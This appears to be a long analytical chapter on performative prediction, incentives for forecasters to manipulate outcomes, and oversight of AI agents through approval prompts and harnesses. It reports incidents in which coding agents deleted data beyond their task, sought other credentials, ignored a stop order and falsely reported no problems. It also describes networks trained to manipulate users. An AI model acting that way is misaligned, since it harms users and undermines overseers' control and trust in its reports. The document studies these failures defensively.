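Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed population of cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model, writing D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on model θ. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data does not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward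 by at least a fixed amount everywhere). Some medical cases show that a stable model can still be a bad one.

### Patients scored as hopeless

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for venovenous ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might withhold it from patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Suppose a model scores patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below that threshold. They stop getting ECMO, more of them die, and the records seem to confirm the low score. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital might not notice, because it would no longer be giving ECMO to such patients. As with detained defendants, the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome that could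 have shown the score to be wrong.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that when doctors withdraw a treatment as futile, the patient's death seems to prove them right. A model that learns from the results of its own predictions could make this problem worse. The article suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves the model less data to learn from. It also suggests studying patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, but those patients may be unusual, since their doctors presumably had some reason to treat them.

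A hospital that monitors its model's accuracy can still miss the harm, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The centre therefore stops giving radiotherapy to the patients it helps most. The table adds invented numbers, with 500 patients in each group.

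| | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 0.71 |

After doctors start using a model, it can separate survivors from non-survivors better than before even if a hundred more patients die within six months as a result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps everyone and doctors start giving it only to the group with the better prognosis, the model's ability to separate patients by outcome, called discrimination, can't fall. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised discrimination by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model divides patients into two groups and doctors previously treated either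 everyone or no one. The study used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often hospitals cause harm in this way.

A model's discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who will have an event from those who won't, can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and their outcomes become more like everyone else's. A hospital that monitored only discrimination might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

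Calibration is more informative here, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, either because treatments stayed the same or because the changes made no difference. A model that improves care must therefore lose its calibration, at least at first.

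The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which would remove the warning. The new model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would continue to withhold treatment from them. About 20% would survive, so the model would be calibrated and performatively stable while the harm continued. The researchers recommend a trial that randomly assigns some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment, instead of what happened under past practice.

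### When the honest forecast has the worst loss

The cancer model caused harm although nothing rewarded it for doing so. A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy and knows how people will respond has a reason to influence them. Suppose that stating a probability p that a new product will sell out makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.6p, because shoppers rush to buy what they expect to run out. An honest forecast must still be right after shoppers have heard it, so p = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the only solution is p = 0.5.

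If the true chance is 0.2 + 0.6p, the earlier formula gives an expected Brier score of 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest, and therefore worst, at p = 0.5.

| Forecast | True chance once shoppers hear it | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the highest loss. A forecaster does best by claiming certainty, which is wrong by 20 percentage points but makes the outcome easier to predict. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives the forecaster an incentive to make a wrong forecast that changes the outcome. Forecasts of 0% and 100% earn the same reward, although the two are very different for the company selling the product.

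Repeated retraining would lead to the honest answer here, which is 50%. If a model first says 30%, the true chance becomes 38%. A model retrained on the results says 38%, which raises the chance to 42.8%, and further retraining brings the forecast closer to 50%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns more generally that a search for stable models can end at the one with the highest loss. A developer who tried to reduce that loss would make the forecasts less honest.

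Weaker influence produces smaller distortions. If forecasting a probability p makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is 25%, with a loss of 0.1875. A forecaster who says 16.7% makes the true chance 23.3% and gets a slightly lower loss, 0.1833.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem is typical. If outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, in a way determined by a broad random process, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and optimal. They also show that, for the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the weaker example, this bound is 0.2 × 33.3 percentage points, or 6.7 points, exactly the gap between 16.7% and 23.3%.

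With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but the reward for precision must then vary enormously across predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying an expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if one knows only a limit on how strongly the prediction influences the outcome.

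Sometimes several different forecasts would be honest. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, however, the AI gets the lowest Brier loss by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and gives a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

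Auditing forecasters and penalising false reports would reduce the incentive to misreport but not remove it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies two simple models of influence. In one, the true chance moves towards the forecast. In the other, extreme forecasts push it towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Unless the chance without any influence is 0%, 50% or 100%, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the truth the best answer, however large the penalty. In the weaker example, an expected penalty of half the squared misreport moves the best forecast from 16.7% to 20.5%, and a penalty 20 times as large moves it to 24.5%, still short of 25%. A fixed payment combined with audits would work in theory, but the auditors would need a way to detect a false probability, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose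 such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Forecasting a world without the forecast

One remedy is to reward the forecaster only when nobody reads the forecast. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In their counterfactual oracle design, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the developers score the oracle only on those occasions. The oracle therefore can't improve its score by influencing readers, but the developers get feedback only from questions whose answers nobody could use at the time.

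The answer is also conditional on nobody reading it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this condition is false as soon as someone does. If the product had a 40% chance of selling out with no forecast, the oracle would output 40%, and shoppers' reaction to that forecast would raise the chance to 44%. The error could be much larger for a bank run, where customers' reactions are the main cause.

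Removing the incentive to manipulate doesn't prevent self-fulfilling harm either. The original cancer model was in effect a counterfactual forecaster, since its 40% prediction was correct for a world where doctors didn't use it. Patients died because the centre treated a low chance of survival as evidence that treatment wouldn't help.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that an oracle will influence events, because people consult it to act on what it tells them. Heitzig sees the danger in an oracle that has several self-consistent answers and must choose among them, since a capable system might use that choice to steer events. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, selected by a fixed rule. Whichever part of the set readers adopt, the resulting chance of the event must still lie within the set. The rule picks the smallest set that contains exactly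 the chances that can arise this way, including the chance if the oracle gives no answer.

If the answer must be an interval, the simple case is one where the true chance rises smoothly with the stated probability and announcing a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause. The interval then runs from the chance with no forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the product, the interval is 40% to 50%.

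The rule makes the oracle's answers less precise, and sometimes uninformative. Heitzig imagines a start-up for which forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if made, while the chance without a forecast is 40%. The smallest set includes 10% but leaves out 80% and 90%, because repeated forecasting from 40% leads downwards. A variant that includes every self-consistent answer runs from 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to every answer it might give, but the data include only their reactions to the answers it gave. Heitzig's results are theorems, and the worked example is a calculation, so neither shows that a trained model would follow the rule.

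### Forecasts that choose what gets tested

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response. A manager might ask how likely options A and B are to succeed and choose the likelier one. The forecast can then affect the result only through the manager's choice. But this approach creates a new incentive, because the manager sees only the result of the chosen option.

Suppose A would succeed with a chance of 0.6 and B with a chance of 0.1. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the manager chooses A and the expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the manager chooses B and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false report cuts the forecaster's expected loss by more than half, but it also lowers the manager's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because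 nobody tries A. If the forecaster does this repeatedly, its record on the options tried will look perfectly calibrated.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that a single forecaster can't be made reliably honest here if the manager always takes the option that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that this holds for every symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't favour some outcomes over others. A rule that favours good outcomes can avoid this problem, but someone then has to specify which outcomes are good.

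The same problem affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a prediction market, traders revise a public forecast and earn money according to how much they improve it. A decision market runs one such market for each option and cancels those for the options not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, and the trader will earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9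 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

### Random choice and shares in the result

Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the decision maker chooses each option with some probability above zero. Suppose the manager takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10%, and divides each loss by the probability of the choice that produced it. The expert's expected total loss is then the expected loss on A plus the expected loss on B, regardless of which looks better. An honest expert expects a total loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while one who says 5% for A expects 0.63.

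This lowers the manager's chance of success from 60% to 55%. A smaller chance of choosing B would reduce that loss, but Hudson points out that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. If B could be catastrophic, the manager may be unwilling to choose it even once.

The manager could instead ask for a recommendation and give the forecaster a share of the result. A share that pays 1 if the project succeeds is worth 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B, so the forecaster recommends A. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from degenerate cases, every scoring rule that makes both the recommendation and the prediction honest amounts to giving or selling the forecaster such shares. If the manager offers shares at a range of prices, the forecaster buys until the price exceeds a share's expected value, which reveals that value.

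The manager learns less this way than from an honest forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the manager can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and the expected value of the recommended option. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of a particular outcome, would tempt the expert to recommend options that are easy to predict. The method also gives the expert a stake in what happens, which developers who build an AI system only to predict usually try to avoid. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's preferences or ability to report them honestly.

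### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes instead using at least two forecasters and rewarding each one for being more accurate than the others. Suppose two forecasters both say 5% for A and 10% for B. The manager chooses B, both forecasters have a loss of 0.09, and neither gains an advantage. If the manager judges each option by its most favourable forecast, either forecaster can get A chosen by reporting A's true probability. That forecaster's loss is then 0.24 and the other's is 0.54, so the honest forecaster is rewarded. Steering the manager towards a predictable option no longer helps, because it makes the task equally easy for both.

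Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium of this competition, the decision maker chooses the best option and all the forecasters report honestly on it. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecast. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss, can achieve this result. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee honesty when one has better information than the others. Forecasts for options that the decision maker does not choose may still be wrong, unless the decision maker sometimes chooses at random.

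### From theorems to trained models

The results on incentives show what a forecaster would do if it maximised its reward and understood its own influence, but not that training produces such a forecaster. Training on past data gives a model no direct reward for influence, because its forecasts can't change outcomes already recorded. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several procedures that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. Consequence-invariant training, part of a later proposal for AI that only predicts, is also meant to remove any reward for a prediction's effects.

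Hudson tested the incentives in small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. A simulated user tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded the networks during training for influencing that choice, and they learned to do so. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but their accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the user's benefit levelled off. Networks trained to compete became more accurate on both measures, and the user's benefit continued to grow. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. Competition between two different forecasts from the same network did this faster and more fully than removing the reward for influence.

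These experiments confirm that networks can learn to manipulate when training rewards it, and that competition can prevent this in a toy setting. They don't show how often training would reward manipulation by accident. Hudson describes several ways this might happen. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or learn to minimise loss on historical data and keep doing so where its answers affect the outcome. Developers might also create the incentive by keeping whichever deployed models have the best record. In the product example, they would discard the honest forecaster, which has a loss of 0.25, and keep the one that always predicts 100%.

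## Actions: what execution adds, and how far human approval helps

A forecast changes an outcome only through the people who act on it, whereas an agent acts directly. Even when the judgment behind an action is sound, carrying it out can go wrong in ways that don't arise with a score or recommendation.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks an agent in the hospital's record software to start sepsis treatment for a patient. The agent consists of a language model, which chooses what to do, and a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. The model plans to check the patient's allergies, order blood cultures and then order an antibiotic. It first writes a tool call requesting the allergy list. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, which may allow it, forbid it or require a person's approval. The rules let the agent read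 allergy lists, so the harness runs the call and returns the result. The list shows that the patient is allergic to penicillin, so the model switches to another drug and writes the next call. When the harness runs the antibiotic order, the pharmacy starts to prepare the drug.

The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or someone ends the session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. A coding session can last hundreds of rounds. The model gets information about the outside world only from the results returned to it. If the record software returned another patient's allergy list, the model could carry out every later step correctly and still harm the patient.

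### What an action must get right

"Give this patient antibiotics" can be good advice and still lead to a bad order. The table lists what else must be right about the order and gives an example of each kind of failure by a real agent. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where people already use agents heavily. The examples are from Zhong and colleagues; Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal incident log; and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which recounts an incident second-hand.

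| Requirement | For the sepsis order | A failure by a real agent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right target and details | The right patient, drug and dose | Trying to delete a file named "~", an agent deleted the user's home folder, which the same symbol stands for | Zhong and colleagues |
| Authority | The hospital has let the agent prescribe, under a named doctor | After a login failed, an agent searched for other credentials without asking | Anthropic |
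| Staying within the task | The agent orders the antibiotic and leaves the patient's other drugs alone | Told to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code | Zhong and colleagues |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel the order before the drip starts | An agent destroyed personal data that had no backup | Zhong and colleagues |
| Ability to be stopped | A doctor or nurse can halt the agent at once | An agent deleting a researcher's emails carried on after she told it to stop | Yan |
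| A record | The chart shows what the agent ordered, when and for whom | An agent reported that no problems had occurred right after erasing a file | Zhong and colleagues |

A more capable model would probably choose the right target more often and stray from the task less. A hospital would still depend on the software and organisation around the model for a way to cancel orders, a stop button and a reliable log. The harness should produce the log, because the model's own account of its actions may be wrong.

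Some developers also place these demands on the model itself. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). Visible reasoning can help people work out why a model took the actions recorded in its log.

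Microsoft's draft code of conduct states what the company wants and is not evidence of how any model behaves. The company intends the 37-page document to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A rule against resisting shutdown depends on how well training instils it, whereas a harness that can end the process works whether or not the model has learned the rule.

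### An incident at Anthropic

In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program, stored locally on one person's computer or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic lists the deletion of remote branches after a misinterpreted instruction among its past incidents. It notes that the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

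If the agent had only recommended deleting the remote branches, the user could have refused, and the same judgment would have done little harm. The agent carried out each step competently, but it treated a loose request as permission for a destructive act the user had not named. Anthropic calls this pattern overeagerness, and its log also includes an attempt to alter the structure of a live database. The account is first-hand, but the company wrote it to introduce a new safeguard, adapted the example for that purpose, and does not describe how much work was lost.

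### How errors accumulate

An agent takes many steps, and any of them can fail. If every step succeeds with probability r and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is rⁿ. The chance of completing 50 steps is about 60% if each step is 99% reliable, and about 8% if each is 95% reliable.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If errors cluster in a few tasks that the agent has badly misunderstood, more than 60% of tasks will be error-free at the same average error rate. Correcting errors can make a larger difference. Suppose the agent checks each step, detects 90% of its errors and redoes those steps. The error rate per step then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to about 95%. Coding agents can often check their work this way, because they can run a program's tests after every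 change.

Checking has this effect only if someone notices the error while it can still be undone. Zhong and colleagues studied incidents in which the agent often carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It did so in 68% of those where its reaction was known. The damage was permanent in 40% of those where it was known whether the damage could be undone. A check by the same model may also repeat the original misunderstanding. For example, an agent that takes "old branches" to include remote branches will check the result and confirm that it deleted the right ones.

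A person can do the checking instead, but this takes time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked over the work, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. The researchers then built a model that places checks to minimise the total time. The table gives a simplified version for the 50-step task, assuming that a check finds every error, that the agent then redoes everything since the last check, and that a check takes as long as two steps.

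| When a person checks | Steps the agent runs, on average | Checks, on average | Total time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 82.6 | 1.7 | 86 |
| After every 10 steps | 55.3 | 5.5 | 66 |
| After every step | 50.5 | 50.5 | 152 |

In a test with 48 participants, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. Zhou and colleagues were trying to save time on work that an agent could redo. Their result is little help in deciding where to check a step like the antibiotic order, because the aim there is to prevent an error from taking effect.

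### Approval turns an action back into a recommendation

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a proposed action before it runs. Until the person approves it, the action is only a recommendation, and a doctor who reads "order this antibiotic at this dose" can still decline. Approval prompts therefore have the same weaknesses as recommendations, including people's tendency to accept wrong advice. Conditions are often worse for a person supervising an agent than for a doctor who receives an occasional alert, because the supervisor may see dozens of prompts in a session while working on something else, and each refusal delays their own task.

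Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They assigned each report one or more causes. The model's behaviour contributed to 168, the limits of the harness to 218, and user review to 105. In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so the actions ran without any human decision. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information. For example, a prompt might name a script without showing which files the script would change. Six reports involved both problems.

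These figures cannot show how often approval fails, because people rarely file a report when a prompt stops a deletion. They do suggest that when review fails, the most common reason is that nobody reviewed the action. Clearer wording would not have directly helped people who had switched the prompts off, but Zhong and colleagues argue that it might have helped them indirectly, since too many uninformative prompts push people to approve everything.

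Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people in the software industry and then surveyed 115 about how they handle AI agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee, explaining the appeal of skipping the prompts, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

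Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care is probably lower.

### A test with planted commands

Approval rates can't show whether people are paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one proposal in a hundred were dangerous.

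Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each tester's coding session, it replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, although an earlier version had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

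The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because none of their own files were at risk in the test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach the command after many prompts. Still, about six in seven testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Even if users at work were three times as likely to catch such a command, they would miss more than half of them.

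### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt usually describes only the next step, which may look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send a file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the agent has permission to send files, but this file contains the raw invoice rows. To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect the request with the original instruction and an earlier step in which the agent built the file.

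The researchers compared four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers using each. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
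| Details, original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoice request, reviewers shown the last kind of prompt read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The prompt also included a quote of the user's instruction and links to the relevant steps, but the reviewer had to decide whether the action broke the instruction.

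Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of arranging them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. All the consequence statements were correct, so the study did not test how people would respond to a wrong one.

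In the flight simulator, adding the word "Verify" to the screen had no effect, perhaps because it gave people nothing new to check. Hossain and colleagues' prompts did give people evidence to check, which probably explains why they did better. But the conditions in that study were unusually favourable, because participants had no other work to do, made only 12 decisions and saw an unsafe request half the time. Anthropic's testers saw an unsafe request among many routine prompts and approved it far more often than Hossain and colleagues' participants did, even when those participants saw the shortest prompt. The commands also differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but real supervision is closer to the testers' situation.

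### When more prompts make an agent less safe

At 33 seconds each, a hundred informative prompts would take 55 minutes to answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that designers should treat a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. Questions about harmless actions use attention that the reviewer will need for dangerous ones, so asking about every action can let more dangerous actions through.

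Turan illustrates this with a simulated reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. With each further request, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Suppose mistakes begin after 25 requests, and an agent takes 200 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, a reviewer who sees all 200 actions catches about 3.8 of the 10. Now suppose a filter selects 40 actions for review.

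| Requests the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 40, from a good filter | 8 | 7.5 |
| 40, from a poor filter | 3 | 2.8 |

Asking for approval less often is safer here only if the filter sends the reviewer at least five of the ten dangerous actions. If it sends fewer, the reviewer never sees most of the dangerous actions, despite having enough attention to review them carefully.

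Turan ran the simulation on 125 mostly difficult examples of actions by coding agents, with rules and a language model scoring the risk of each. For a reviewer with a limit of 25, the safest policy asked about 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when asking about every action. For a reviewer with a limit of 50, the safest policy asked about 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when asking about every action. The safest policies still asked about most actions because the filter was weak.

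The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's experiment provides some support for this assumption. However, few testers refused the dangerous command even early in a session, which suggests that the simulated reviewer is far too reliable at the start. If people miss most dangers even when they are fresh, showing them fewer prompts will reduce fatigue but won't make their approval reliable.

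### Asking only before irreversible steps

One way to limit the demands on people's attention is for an agent to ask for approval only before steps that nobody can undo. If an agent edits a paragraph badly, the user can restore the old version, but an email to a client can't be taken back. A doctor can cancel the sepsis order until the nurse starts the drip, so the most important check may be at the bedside rather than when the agent places the order. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should state whether an action can be undone and how. People they interviewed already took this into account, for example by relying on backups when an agent might delete something.

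Yan's experiment is the closest test of this approach. Yan divided 113 people without a software background among three designs. Each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. In 7 of these, the agent went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. In one design, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions with none of these consequences ran automatically.

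| When the agent asked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| When a language model judged it necessary | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| According to the user's rules for consequences | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules removed about 40% of the prompts, but after adjustment, people who used them blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people whom the agent asked about every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so automatic permission was not the main reason for the difference. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

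The reason they approved so many is unclear. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants, but that can't explain why the overall share of blocked actions fell. Participants may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added some participants to this group without random assignment, which could have affected the comparison.

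The result counts against assuming that people who see fewer prompts will judge each one more carefully, but it does not refute the argument about limited attention. Answering all 18 prompts took less than two and a half minutes on average, which is too short for the kind of decline Anthropic observed after 50. People may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. When asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

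A rule based on irreversibility also requires the harness to recognise an irreversible step in advance. Deleting a file is harmless if a backup exists. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, but it can leak a password, and a leak can't be undone. In the invoice case, the user could have deleted the file at any time before the agent sent it, and sending it looked routine. Reversible damage can also become permanent if people discover it too late. Among the incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, users noticed it only later in about 10%.

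### Reviewing the plan or the result

A person could instead approve the agent's whole plan before it starts. This takes one decision, and seeing the steps together gives the reviewer a better chance of noticing that they add up to something the user forbade. People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This does not prove that they catch more dangers by reviewing plans, because a user may reject a safe plan just to ask for a different approach.

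A plan is also only a forecast of what the agent will do. The sepsis agent planned to order one antibiotic, then read the allergy list and chose another. That was the right decision, but the doctor had not approved the second drug. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan is therefore a safeguard only if the harness checks each later action against the plan and requires new approval for any significant departure. The plan also has to be specific, because almost any action would fit "treat the infection". If it named the drug and dose, the agent would need new approval to change antibiotics after the allergy check.

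Reviewing the results avoids this problem, provided they can wait to take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and return to an earlier state. The user must still approve access to sensitive files beforehand, because a later review can't undo a leak. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user.

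A list of changed files is easier to judge than a series of commands because the reviewer doesn't have to predict what each command will do. But the last step is still an approval prompt, which could be long after a session of several hundred steps. The tests show that harmful changes could still be rejected, but not that people would spot them.

A hospital could use the same approach by holding an agent's orders until a doctor signs them. The agent could then correct its own mistakes before anything reached the pharmacy, and the doctor would review one complete set of orders instead of answering a prompt at every step. But a patient in septic shock would get no antibiotic until the doctor signed, and that delay can be dangerous.

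## Whether language models act on what they say

A hospital that can't have a doctor check every order in time might test the agent before giving it access to patients' records. The easiest test is to ask it questions, such as how likely sepsis was in past cases or whether it would carry out an improper request. The answers are a good guide only if the model acts in line with them once it has tools. Researchers have tested whether models hold back when they say they are unsure, and whether they avoid doing what they have refused to do.

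### Answering when unsure

RiskEval, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), gives a model a question and a scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. The model also states its confidence, c. Answering is worth c − (1 − c)L on average, so it pays only if

c ≥ L / (1 + L).

The confidence threshold again depends on two losses: L points for a wrong answer and 1 point for withholding a correct one. If L is 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. A model that is 70% confident can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points from answering, so it should abstain.

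Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties of up to 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then recalculated the results by applying the rule to each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Utility is the number of points divided by 1 + L, which makes scores comparable across penalties.

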